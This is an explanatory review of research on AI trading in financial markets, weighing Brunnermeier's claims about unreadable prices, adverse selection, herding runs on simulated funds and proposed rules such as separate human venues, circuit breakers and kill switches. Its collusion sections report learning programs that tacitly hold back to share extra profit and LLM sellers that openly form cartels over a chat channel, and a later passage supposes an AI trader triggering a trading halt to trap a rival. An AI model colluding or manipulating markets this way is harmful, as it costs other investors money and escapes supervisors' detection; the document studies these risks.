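The signal is a piece of private news and is positive if the news is good. The coefficient β measures how strongly, and in which direction, trading on the news moves the price. Suppose the price rises by 2. The signal was 1 if β is 2, and 4 if β is 0.5. If β is −1, the signal was −2, so the news was bad. β can be negative, as when share prices rise on weak employment figures because traders expect the central bank to cut interest rates. An observer who can't rule out any of these three values can't even tell whether the news was good.

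Brunnermeier expects β to become unknowable because each AI trader responds to news through a model that nobody can translate. The combined behaviour of many such traders, all adapting to one another, is also unlikely to follow a simple rule. In Rajan's summary, people can work back from a price when they know what the traders are maximising, but they may not know this when the traders are AIs.

Traders never knew β exactly, though, and a rough estimate is often enough. If β lies between 1.6 and 2.5, a price move of 2 implies a signal between 0.8 and 1.25. Traders can also estimate β without any theory, by comparing past price moves with the news that came out later. As with the record on aspirin, these estimates are reliable only while the underlying relationship stays the same, and β may change whenever trading firms replace their systems. Brunnermeier's argument therefore depends at least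 as much on how quickly the market's behaviour changes as on how opaque the AI is.

The rule was also poorly understood before AI agents arrived. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, tested how well different methods explain share price moves around companies' earnings announcements, using only information available at the time. Standard methods explained 8 percent of the variation. The best AI systems explained close to 20 percent and produced rules that people can read. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, one rule was that good news is often already in the price, so even 20 percent growth may not move a stock. Here AI helps people read prices, a possibility Brunnermeier's scenario largely leaves out. But about four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained, and a rule learned from today's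 market might not hold after a large increase in AI trading.

### The strong form of market efficiency

Eugene Fama set out three versions of the efficient market hypothesis in 1970. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices. The semi-strong form adds all public information, and the strong form adds private information. Brunnermeier thinks the strong form loses its "epistemic foundation" when nobody can infer information from prices.

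The efficient market hypothesis is usually about whether anyone can profit from information that the price doesn't yet reflect. A price could in principle reflect every private fact and still be unreadable, and Brunnermeier accepts that information may be present but impossible to extract. Unreadable prices may also come to reflect less information, because in the standard theory traders help spread private information through the market by learning from the price and trading on what they learn.

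Few economists would be troubled if the strong form failed, however. Grossman and Stiglitz had already shown that it can't be exactly true if research costs money, and Fama himself noted that company insiders could profit from what they knew. But in practice, prices would become less useful, including to central banks that look to them for clues about the economy.

### Who stays in the market

Brunnermeier expects less-equipped traders to withdraw, as the owners of good used cars do in Akerlof's market. A share dealer faces much the same problem as a used-car buyer. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $95 or $105, and only AI traders know which. A dealer offers to buy at $99 and sell at $101. She earns an average of $1 on each trade with an ordinary investor, but she loses $4 on each trade with an AI trader, who buys only if the share is worth $105 and sells only if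 it is worth $95. If a quarter of her trades are with AI traders, she loses an average of 25 cents a trade.

To break even, she has to set her prices $1.25 either side of $100. That makes trading more expensive for everyone, so some ordinary investors leave. If AI traders then account for half of her business, she needs a margin of $2.50, and more investors leave.

This is ordinary asymmetric information. Normally the damage is limited because others can gradually infer from the price what the informed traders know. Brunnermeier argues that others could no longer do this, so people would leave sooner and markets would break down more easily. He may be underestimating the dealer. If AI traders keep buying from her, she can conclude that the share is probably worth $105 and raise her price, even if she has no idea how they know. She would be at serious risk only if they had learned to disguise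 their trades, for instance by selling a little before buying a lot.

Less informative prices can even help people share risk. A farmer can insure her crop against hail, but not once every insurer knows from a perfect forecast that hail is coming. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Brunnermeier mentions it and adds that it can be better for nobody to be informed than for only some people to be informed, as happens in his scenario.

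He also expects passive investing, which usually means buying a fund that holds the whole market, to lose some of its appeal. Passive investors rely on other people's research to keep prices roughly right. If prices become less reliable, doing one's own research should pay better, and that research would tend to put some information back into prices.

But an index investor only needs prices to be fair on average, so she doesn't have to read them. Active investors as a group hold the rest of the market, so before costs they earn the same average return as she does, and one of them can do better only if another does worse. A human who gives up her index fund to pick shares may end up trading against AI agents she cannot understand, so passive investing could become more attractive to her. Brunnermeier's prediction is more plausible for firms with their own good AI.

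### Leaning against a price move

A market is steadier when some traders buy after an unjustified fall and sell after an unjustified rise. To do this, they have to judge whether the move was justified. Suppose a share drops from $100 to $90. If the drop happened because a fund had to sell in a hurry, the price will return to $100. If it happened because somebody discovered bad news, the price will fall further, to $80. A trader who is 80 percent sure that it was a forced sale expects to gain $6 a share by buying. If AI traders caused the drop and she has no idea why they sold, she may put the odds at fifty-fifty, expect to gain nothing and stay out.

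She can lose money even if she is right. If she buys at $90 with $20 of her own money and $70 of borrowed money, and the price falls to $80 before it recovers, she has lost half her stake and her lender may force her to sell. Economists call this **noise-trader risk**, the danger that traders without real information will push a mispriced asset even further from its true value before it returns. Brunnermeier thinks AI traders will create a similar risk for people with short horizons. The AI traders may be very well informed, but people who can't tell face much the same risk. Forced sales would then push the price down further, as in the spiral he described with Pedersen, so people could end up amplifying shocks.

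A pension fund with no debts and decades to wait could still buy. Brunnermeier notes that algorithms already supply most of the market's liquidity, so a retreat by human traders might hardly matter on a normal day. It would matter when the algorithms stop trading or all sell together. He cites the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, as an early warning.

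Rajan asked whether AI might do better than people here, by not panicking when they do. Paul Kedrosky, a research fellow at MIT, described an experiment on this in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the transcript of a conference panel. He and his colleagues gave language models thinly disguised versions of seven financial upheavals, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models generally predicted that the crises would turn out fine, and overstated the importance of trivial events.

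An AI trader with this tendency would probably buy during a panic, as Rajan hopes. If the panic were groundless, its buying would steady the market. In a crisis like 2008, it would buy too early and might run out of money while prices were still falling. Kedrosky called the work "purely experimental". A model's response to a written scenario may differ from what a trading system does with real money.

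### When people use AI for research

The best evidence from real markets concerns AI that helps people choose trades. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, had ChatGPT answer questions about companies from the transcripts of their earnings calls. They checked how much its answers helped to explain each hedge fund's trades beyond what ordinary financial data could. By this measure, 21 percent of hedge funds were using generative AI in 2022, about 40 percent in 2023 and nearly 60 percent in 2024. In a survey of 33 of the funds, the figures were 21, 33 and 63 percent. Among the users, 91 percent said they used it to process data and text.

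Share prices tend to react too little to earnings news at first and then drift in the same direction for weeks. Sheng and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, stocks held more heavily by AI-reliant funds reacted more strongly in the first two days and drifted less over the next 60. AI seems to have brought public news into prices faster, which doesn't fit the view that it simply makes prices less informative.

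The results for liquidity were mixed. In 2022, the gap between buying and selling prices was wider for stocks that these funds traded heavily, and the effect was seven times as large on days with earnings news. This is the dealer's problem from the earlier example. By 2024 the effect had disappeared, possibly because most hedge funds now had the same tool. But ordinary investors may not have caught up. Investment companies other than hedge funds gained no significant extra return from using AI, and neither did small or young hedge funds.

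Faster prices may also reflect less information about the more distant future. On the Atlanta Fed panel, the finance professor Thierry Foucault described his research with Olivier Dessaint and Laurent Frésard on US equity analysts. The analysts' forecasts of company earnings over the next year or so have improved, but their forecasts for two to four years ahead have worsened. The researchers link this to new kinds of data that are informative mainly about the near future. Foucault also worries that firms with powerful AI will extract information from other people's trades and leave less profit for those who do the original research.

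### More analysis and fewer discoveries

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) shows how prices could contain fewer new facts even if everyone could read those prices. An investor might hear from a supplier that a company's orders are strong. This is new information to the market, whereas an AI system that finds a pattern in the company's published accounts is interpreting information that was already public. As AI gets better at predicting sales from the accounts, the supplier's news changes the investor's forecast less, so she trades less on it and the price reflects less of it.

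But the price carries more of the AI's analysis, which helps people who couldn't have done it themselves. Shimao calculated both effects in a model market. As advanced AI spread, prices contained about 13 percent less information beyond what advanced analysis could extract from public data, but gave about 36 percent more information to an observer with simpler tools. In a second market, simulated with neural networks, seeing the price became 12.4 percent more valuable to a limited observer forecasting dividends and 6.8 percent less valuable to an advanced one.

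This is the opposite of what Brunnermeier predicts for less-equipped traders. They benefit from AI's work without understanding it, because they can learn from experience how prices relate to dividends. But Shimao fixed the trading strategies before measuring the effects in the neural market, so that relationship could settle. When the networks kept retraining on fresh data, some of their coefficients continued to drift. Brunnermeier worries about a market in which this never stops.

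Shimao also used real data on 58,807 quarterly results of US companies. Adding the share price, market value and latest monthly return cut the forecasting error of a simple model by 0.60 percent, and that of a richer model by 0.14 percent. This fits the idea that people with weaker tools learn more from prices. But the effects are tiny, and the test did not measure whether more AI trading had changed them.

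### When AI chooses the trades

Much less is known about AI that trades on its own interpretation of the world with little human judgement. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) looked for hedge funds that say they use AI to predict prices and generate trading signals. Such funds made up about 2.7 percent of the hedge funds in their sample in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). People may still approve the trades at some of these funds.

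Before 2017 these funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month, but the researchers have found no reliable difference since then. In Shimao's simulation, the value of upgrading to better AI fell by 44 percent as rivals adopted it. This is one possible explanation, though trading strategies of all kinds tend to stop working once others copy them. The funds are probably too small to have much influence on prices, so the lack of visible harm so far is not very reassuring. The figures also leave out trading firms that aren't hedge funds.

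In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) come closer to testing an autonomous agent. They had a language model rate how attractive individual US stocks were. The stocks it ranked highest went on to do well, but the advantage faded quickly further down the list, and the lowest-ranked stocks did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu suspect this is because good news is easy to recognise online, while companies obscure bad news. If many agents like this one were trading, prices might absorb good news faster than bad. Chen and Pu did not test the agent's effect on prices, though.

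Foucault described an experiment that bears more directly on Brunnermeier's claim. He and his colleagues let self-learning algorithms set the price of an asset in a laboratory market. The algorithms usually settled on prices that were not the most competitive, which would make trading more expensive for investors. Foucault said it was very easy to describe what the algorithms did, but very difficult to predict or explain it. Even so, an investor could have found a pattern in the prices once the algorithms had stopped learning. That would be harder in a real market, where competing firms keep changing their systems.

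## Collusion and herding among AI traders

The pricing algorithms in Foucault's experiment settled on uncompetitive prices although nobody had told them to cooperate. Brunnermeier fears that AI traders will do the same in real markets and that nobody will be able to prove it. He also cites research on AI investors who all withdraw their money at once. This is an example of herding, in which traders all do the same thing at the same time, often leaving every one of them worse off. It differs from collusion, in which traders hold back from competing and share the extra profit.

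### Holding back without an agreement

Collusion is tacit when traders or firms sustain joint profits without any agreement or communication. Suppose two traders both know that an asset priced at $100 will pay $112 tonight. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the same final price for every unit. One trader's profit then depends on both orders:

| | Rival buys 3 | Rival buys 4 |
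|---|---|---|
| **She buys 3** | $18 | $15 |
| **She buys 4** | $20 | $16 |

Each trader earns more by buying four, whatever her rival does. If both reason this way, they earn $16 each, although they could have earned $18 each if both had bought three.

Repetition can change this. If she buys four while he buys three, she gains an extra $2 today. If he responds by buying four in each of the next two rounds, she loses $2 each time, which is more than she gained by cheating. He can suspect cheating without seeing her order, because the price will have risen to $107 when he expected $106. But the price is an imperfect signal, since someone else may have bought the extra unit.

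### How a program learns to collude

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), the traders are Q-learning programs. Each program keeps its estimates of long-run profit, called Q, in a table with one entry for each action in each situation. After each round it updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

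Here α is the weight on new experience and δ is the value of a dollar next round compared with a dollar now. The study mostly sets α to 0.01 and δ to 0.95. With these values, if the old estimate for buying three is 350, the profit is 18 and the best next estimate is 360, the new estimate is 350.1. Sometimes the program picks an action at random to see what happens, but it does this less often as training goes on.

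The simulated market has four kinds of participant. Two speculators, each run by its own program, know exactly what the asset will be worth. A noise trader buys or sells at random. Routine investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk, ignore the news and buy more when the price is below the asset's usual value. A market maker sees only the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, so she cannot tell whose orders are whose. She sets a price that balances the cost of holding unsold stock against the cost of mispricing the asset. The asset then pays out and expires, and a new one replaces it.

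Each program receives the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. It does not receive its rival's orders and cannot send messages. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. This took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

When random orders were small and there were many routine investors, the programs captured about 75 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Their profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level. (In the two-trader example, which follows the study's formulas, that would be $17.50 each.) They did this by learning to place small orders after moderate price moves and to punish big moves with large orders. Early in training, large orders looked best because they paid well against a rival acting at random. Once both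 programs placed large orders regularly, profits fell, and so did the programs' estimates of what large orders would earn. Through occasional experiments, they then found that small orders paid better after a moderate price move. Small orders kept the next price moderate too, which reinforced the pattern. Both programs still placed large orders after a big price move.

Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order that pushed the price against the programs. The programs did not react to a tiny disturbance, but after each of three larger ones they traded aggressively in the next round and somewhat aggressively in the round after. They reacted the same way when the researchers forced one program to cheat. Collusion disappeared when the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs.

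### Collusion by shared over-caution

The programs also earned extra profits when random orders were large, but for a different reason. Suppose a program places a large buy order and the noise trader happens to buy too. The price rises sharply, the program loses heavily, and it lowers its estimate of what large orders earn. It then avoids them, so it rarely learns that the loss was bad luck. If the noise trader sells instead, the program makes a large profit and overestimates what large orders earn, but it keeps placing them and soon corrects the mistake. Over time, both programs become too cautious. Each would earn more by placing larger orders, but because neither does, both earn more than they would under competition.

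This time a program did not react when the researchers made its rival cheat. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". They accept that some earlier researchers might not count the second as collusion.

Over-caution also took over when there were few routine investors, whatever the size of the random orders. The market maker then concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders she receives, so speculators trade gently to hide what they know. Random orders end up dominating the price, and the programs can't use it to detect cheating. The study gives average profits and losses for all three markets, in the model's own units:

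| Market | What sustains collusion | Each speculator gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many routine investors, small random orders | Punishment | about 54 | Routine investors, 108 |
| Many routine investors, large random orders | Over-caution | about 54 | Routine investors, 88; noise traders, 20 |
| Few routine investors | Over-caution | about 0.54 | Noise traders, 1.08 |

The speculators would make most of these gains even if they competed, because they know the asset's value and the others don't. In the first market, collusion accounts for only about a tenth of their profit.

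Either kind of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate. In the two-trader example, the asset is worth $112, and its price reaches $108 under competition but only $106 under full collusion. Both kinds of collusion declined as the number of speculators rose, although in the first market the decline began only with the fourth speculator. Making the programs more patient strengthened collusion by punishment but had almost no effect on over-caution.

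Real firms may find collusion harder to learn. The two programs spent millions of rounds adapting to each other in a market whose basic conditions never changed. Dou and colleagues point out that trading firms often train such programs in private simulations. Two programs trained separately might not respond to each other's punishments.

### The claim about pump-and-dump schemes

Brunnermeier cites this study for his statement that collusion among AI traders "enables undetectable pump-and-dump schemes". In a pump-and-dump, manipulators buy an asset to drive its price above its value, then sell it to people who expect the rise to continue. That could not happen in the simulation, because each asset expires after one round and nobody can resell it. The colluding programs also buy too little when the news is good, so the price rises less than it should. Dou and colleagues leave bubbles and crashes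 to future work. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview with Dou and Goldstein, uses the phrase "market manipulation", but for collusive trading in general.

Brunnermeier adds that illiquid markets make the scheme cheap and that a crowd of colluding traders would hide the manipulator. The study gives little support for either point, since the programs learned to punish only in markets where many routine investors were ready to absorb their orders, and collusion weakened as the number of speculators grew.

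The word "undetectable" also needs qualifying. The researchers easily detected the punishments by disturbing the market and watching the response, but they controlled the market and both programs. An outsider with only price data would find this much harder. The study supports the more modest claim that programs can learn to earn collusive profits without messages or intent, in which case an investigator would find no evidence of either.

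### A run on a simulated fund

Brunnermeier's other source is about herding. In *Ex Machina* by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, a European Central Bank working paper, AI investors decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can act. Anyone who redeems gets 1 immediately. To pay her, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells in a hurry. If W investors redeem, each one who stays later receives

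2s × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At a strength of 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody redeems, but only 0.79 if the other 29 active investors all do. She should stay if she expects fewer than 20 of them to leave. Below a strength of 0.5 everyone should redeem, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do, as in a bank run.

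The researchers trained Q-learning investors in 25 runs of 500,000 rounds each. They also gave the problem to 30 instances of the language model DeepSeek R1, and repeated this three times. Both kinds of investor made the right choice when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong. In the middle range, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at a strength of about 0.56, as if each thought the others were equally likely to redeem or stay. The language models disagreed, even though they all had the same instructions and the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Some expected the others to stay and stayed themselves, while others prepared for the worst and redeemed.

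Anand and colleagues then made the fund risky, so that it returned 2 with probability s and nothing otherwise. The average return was unchanged. The language models calculated the average and behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learners kept redeeming until the fund's strength, s, reached about 0.85. At 0.8, they redeemed for a certain 1, although staying would have returned 1.05 on average even if all the other active investors had left, and 1.60 if they had stayed too.

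The researchers call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on any stove lid again. The programs' α was 0.1, so each default cut the estimated value of staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row reduce an estimate of 1.60 to 0.94, below the 1 that redeeming pays. At a strength of 0.8, any given five rounds have a 1 in 3,125 chance of all ending in default, but the programs play many thousands of rounds. Early on, a program may stay again at random and correct its estimate, but later it rarely tries staying. When the researchers raised the payment after a default from nothing to 0.75 and kept the average return the same, the programs switched to staying at a strength about 0.2 lower.

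This is much the same learning error as the over-caution in Dou and colleagues' market. The error raised the traders' joint profits there at other people's expense, but here it costs the investors money and drains the fund, so a supervisor looking for suspiciously high profits would miss it.

When each investor received a slightly different estimate of the fund's strength, the language models all applied the same rule, redeeming if the estimate was below a certain threshold. At a strength of 0.55, with errors of up to 0.05 in the estimates, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. Such differences also kept many Q-learners from all redeeming together, though too many still redeemed. A market would lose this protection if everyone bought the same forecast.

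### Markets of language models

Other experiments give language models goods to sell or assets to trade. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026), two language-model sellers of the same product kept prices above the competitive level without being told to. The effect was stronger when the sellers could communicate, and the results varied between English and Portuguese.

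*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a more blatant case. Models from every major developer were told to maximise profit in a simulated market and given an optional chat channel. They repeatedly used it to form cartels, and one model proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round. The models colluded explicitly, in messages an investigator could read, so this case is closer to a traditional price-fixing ring than to the silent coordination that Brunnermeier fears.

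Studies disagree about how sensibly language models trade assets. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, put models into a classic laboratory market, sometimes with copies of one model and sometimes with several different models. The models generally kept the price near the asset's fundamental value. By contrast, Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, report that language models in a simulated auction showed behavioural patterns familiar from human investors. The disagreement may be due to differences in the models and market rules, and suggests that a supervisor shouldn't assume one AI trader will behave like another.

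Paul Kedrosky's simulation, which he described on the Atlanta Fed panel, is more alarming. He and his colleagues added AI traders that watch the whole market and adapt to it. Once these made up about 6 percent of the market, or even less, trading became synchronised and one crisis followed another. The threshold may depend heavily on how they modelled the other traders.

### Portfolio insurance and a nursery rhyme

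Rajan asked whether correlated behaviour is the greatest danger, and gave the example of portfolio insurance in 1987. Many large funds had adopted a rule for limiting their losses by selling share futures as prices fell. When prices fell sharply on 19 October, the funds following the rule sold more, which pushed prices down further. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent that day.

These funds weren't colluding and didn't want to sell into a crash. The rule's inventors had explained and marketed it, but investors didn't have a good idea of how much money was following it. Herding can therefore be dangerous even when everybody understands each trader's strategy, so making AI more explainable would not be enough to prevent it.

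To see how likely correlated behaviour is, Rajan asked three chatbots to rewrite the first verse of "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly. ChatGPT changed a few words, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a new verse with different rhymes, and Gemini turned the verse into two sentences of prose. Rajan took these differences as a sign of diversity.

The test shows very little about trading. He reported one answer from each chatbot to a question with many acceptable answers, whereas a trader facing a sudden fall in prices mostly has to choose between buying, selling and waiting. Systems that differ in style can also agree on substance, as in all three versions, where the lamb has a white fleece and goes wherever Mary goes. Kim and colleagues' finding that different models tend to make the same mistakes is more relevant, though it comes from exam questions rather than trades.

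### Liability for outcomes

Brunnermeier suggests reversing the burden of proof and making firms liable for collusive outcomes, because AI traders may leave no messages and no readable intent. Dou and colleagues agree that current competition law, which relies on evidence of communication or shared intent, leaves a gap. Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling such outcomes collusion. He asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent.

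Legislators could answer that it doesn't matter whether the behavior is called collusion, since product-liability law already makes manufacturers pay for some defects without proof of intent. The harder practical problem is deciding what the competitive outcome would have been. Dou and colleagues could calculate it because they had simulated the market. A court that saw a firm earning 10 percent more than expected could not easily tell collusion from skill or luck.

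Over-caution is especially hard to address under a broad liability rule, because a firm whose program trades timidly after bad losses would be liable for not trading more aggressively. The firm might leave the market to avoid that risk. A narrower rule could let supervisors test a firm's program, much as the researchers did, by showing it a price that suggests a rival has cheated. If the program responded by trading at a loss to both itself and the rival, the firm would have to explain why. This test would detect learned punishments but not over-caution.

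### Batch auctions and coarser data

Brunnermeier also wants to make it harder for traders to monitor and punish one another. One of his tools is the frequent batch auction, in which an exchange collects orders for a short time, perhaps a second, and fills them all at a single price. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed such auctions in 2015 for a different purpose, which was to end trading firms' costly race to be a fraction of a second faster.

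The best evidence on whether batch auctions would prevent collusion is discouraging. In Dou and colleagues' simulated market, the programs colluded even though trading already worked much like a batch auction, with orders arriving together and the market maker setting one price for each round. The programs could not identify who had cheated, which is the information Brunnermeier hopes to conceal, but they only needed to detect that the price had moved too far.

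Slower auctions might reduce collusion by delaying the punishment, since less patient programs colluded less in the simulation. But the delay would have to be long. A trader who can gain $2 now is unlikely to do so if she expects to lose $4 over the next two minutes as a result, because a two-minute delay hardly makes the loss matter less to her. Random clearing times would make it harder to slip in an order at the last moment. But timing within a round played no part in the simulation, so there is no reason to expect that they would have stopped the collusion there.

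Coarser public data has better support, since collusion by punishment disappeared when the programs could not see the previous price. But a real exchange could hardly hide its prices from traders, and rounding them might only blur the signal. Rounding would also make prices less useful to everyone else. If the programs learn from noisier results, they may shift from punishment to over-caution. Dou and colleagues warn that limits on a program's memory or complexity could have this effect.

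More competition was the only change that weakened both kinds of collusion in the simulation. A supervisor could increase competition by making it easier for new trading firms to enter the market, without reading any trading programs. But this would not help stop a run if the new firms sold on the same signals as everyone else.

### Requiring different systems

Brunnermeier's last proposal is to require diversity among trading systems. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) provides a theoretical reason for it by showing how two sellers who delegate pricing to the same language model can end up colluding, because the model's bias affects both. Two firms that choose the same supplier for good commercial reasons could therefore coordinate without intending to.

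Brunnermeier and Rajan both cite Anand and colleagues in favour of diversity, but that study tested Q-learners and language models in separate funds and left mixed groups to future research. It also shows that AI agents with the same design can behave differently, since instances of one language model disagreed about whether to redeem. Conversely, in 1987 separate firms with separate managers followed the same selling rule.

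A rule based on the number of designs could therefore miss the danger. Anand and colleagues recommend that supervisors first collect data on the kinds of AI that investors use and how the investors trained them. Supervisors could go further and give every large firm's system the same test, such as a simulated 10 percent fall in share prices within an hour. If systems controlling most of the money would sell, the market has a herding problem, no matter how many suppliers built them. Supervisors would then know roughly how much selling to expect, which the funds did not know in 1987.

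## Proposed rules for financial markets

Supervisors who have tested large firms' trading systems may know how much those firms would sell in a crash, but they still need a way to contain the selling. Brunnermeier proposes several rules to do this and to deal with AI products that go wrong in other ways. Because he assumes that supervisors cannot read AI traders' strategies, he prefers simple rules that work tolerably well in many situations to finely tuned ones that depend on knowing how traders will behave.

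### A separate market for people

Brunnermeier proposes dividing trading between a venue for slow, simple orders and a venue for fast orders, which AI would dominate. A single market makes it easier to find a buyer and spreads risk more widely, but it exposes everyone to whatever the AI traders do. He compares the division to the watertight compartments of a ship. Trading would be less efficient on ordinary days, but people would stay in practice and could still trade if the AI venue failed.

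The share dealer in the earlier example charged everyone more because some of her customers were AI traders who knew more than she did. On the slow venue, without those traders, she could offer ordinary investors better prices. But she would still have to watch the AI venue. If the price there rose from $100 to $105 while she was still selling at $101, anyone who noticed could buy from her and resell there for a profit of up to $4 a share. She would soon copy the AI venue's prices, and the slow market would then have the price swings it was meant to avoid.

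A trader on the slow venue who copied the AI venue's prices would do little harm to the slow venue's role as a fallback if she could set prices herself when the AI venue failed. After years of copying, though, she might no longer know how. A regulator could keep the two venues separate by banning people from using both, but that would cut the slow venue off from most potential buyers and sellers. Brunnermeier lists the right balance between separation and access among the main questions for further research.

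Keeping AI out would also be hard. An exchange can slow orders down, but it cannot tell whether a person or an AI system chose them, since an investor can ask an AI system what to buy and enter the order herself. The venue would slow trading without guaranteeing that its traders were thinking for themselves.

Some exchanges already slow trading with a "speed bump", a short delay between an order's arrival and its execution. It protects dealers from faster traders who rush to trade at old prices when news breaks, before dealers can change them. In 2019 the German derivatives exchange Eurex began delaying orders for French share options by 3 milliseconds if they would trade immediately, but let dealers update their quotes without delay. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, found that the gap between buying and selling quotes on Eurex narrowed by 15.9 percent in the short term,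 although trading volume fell by 5.1 percent. Some of the fastest traders seem to have moved to Euronext, a rival exchange without the delay. Quotes improved there too, which is encouraging because one theoretical model had predicted that they would worsen.

Other delays have had similar benefits. The American exchange IEX delays orders by 350 microseconds, and Hu (2019), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that average trading costs fell when IEX became a full exchange. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found that longer delays improved liquidity on the betting exchange Betfair.

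A random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds worked less well on TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, where traders could avoid it on some orders by paying a higher fee. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that fast dealers used the exemption to watch a large investor's order reach other exchanges and then withdraw their offers on Alpha before the rest of the order arrived. Those dealers earned more, but dealers elsewhere widened their quotes, and the total cost of trading rose. Not all research on Alpha's redesign finds such harm, but the case shows how an exemption from a protective delay can give the fastest traders an advantage.

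None of these delays tests Brunnermeier's main idea. Nobody can change a quote by hand in 3 milliseconds, so the dealers who benefit must be using algorithms. IEX's new options exchange even helps them. Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel's Petition Against IEX Options* explains that the exchange's software detects when prices on different exchanges are out of step and speeds up updates to traders' quotes. Slower venues can evidently attract liquidity, but much of it might vanish if the algorithms failed.

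A human venue would also be small. If it normally handled 5 percent of trading and the AI venue closed, it could face 20 times its usual business. Brunnermeier expects only "essential activity" to move there, so a regulator would have to decide beforehand which trades are essential. The regulator might also have to pay dealers to stay open on quiet days.

US law allows some slowing of this kind. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the SEC's approval of IEX's options exchange, arguing that the exchange's delay favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants" (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny*, 2026). A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*, 2026). A venue that openly banned AI traders would discriminate more directly and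 might not survive a similar challenge.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading after a large price move. On 29 July 2026, for example, South Korea's exchange halted share trading for 20 minutes after the KOSPI index fell by more than 8 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Brunnermeier thinks halts have helped contain flash crashes. Halts give people time to work out what has happened and let slower buyers arrive.

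But traders who expect a halt may bring it about. Suppose an exchange will stop trading when an index is down 5 percent, and the index is down 4.5 percent. A fund that had planned to sell gradually over the afternoon may sell everything at once for fear of being locked in. If many funds do this, they push the index past the limit. Economists call this the **magnet effect**.

The best-known example is from China in January 2016. A new rule there stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index moved 5 percent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7 percent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit the 5 percent limit at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and the market closed for the day at 1:33. On 7 January the index hit the first limit at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the market opened, and the second at 9:58, about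 a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined second-by-second prices of share-index futures from those days. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, but ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price move would be downward stayed about the same. More traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of offers to trade with them did not increase. The researchers found no such link between the index level and jumps in a comparison period without circuit breakers.

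The halts were probably not the only cause of the fall. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) notes that a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. The limits were also unusually tight, since they would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer. But China's regulator accepted that the rule had amplified volatility. Individual investors dominate China's market, according to *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, so AI traders might respond differently to halts.

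Evidence on the magnet effect from other markets is mixed. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 brief halts on two European venues and found that trading slowed as prices approached the limit. This held whether or not the exchange had disclosed the limit, and at different levels of high-frequency trading. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, similarly found that American traders held back before the four market-wide halts of March 2020. But Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which volatility rises sharply near the limit, and their data supported it. The design of the rule probably matters a great deal. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts by volatility instead of the price level, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

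Brunnermeier worries that AI traders would deliberately exploit any such rule. For example, if the index is down 4.9 percent and an AI trader predicts that a rival fund must sell $200 million of shares that day to repay a lender, the AI trader could make a small sale that triggers the halt and leaves the rival unable to sell. When trading resumes, the rival has to sell quickly, and the AI trader can buy at a low price. A human manipulator could try this too, and Brunnermeier cites no case of an AI system doing it. The tactic would be cheap only when the market was already close to the limit, as it may well be in a crisis.

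### Kill switches

A kill switch would stop all AI trading while leaving other trading open. The Bank of England is exploring the idea, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

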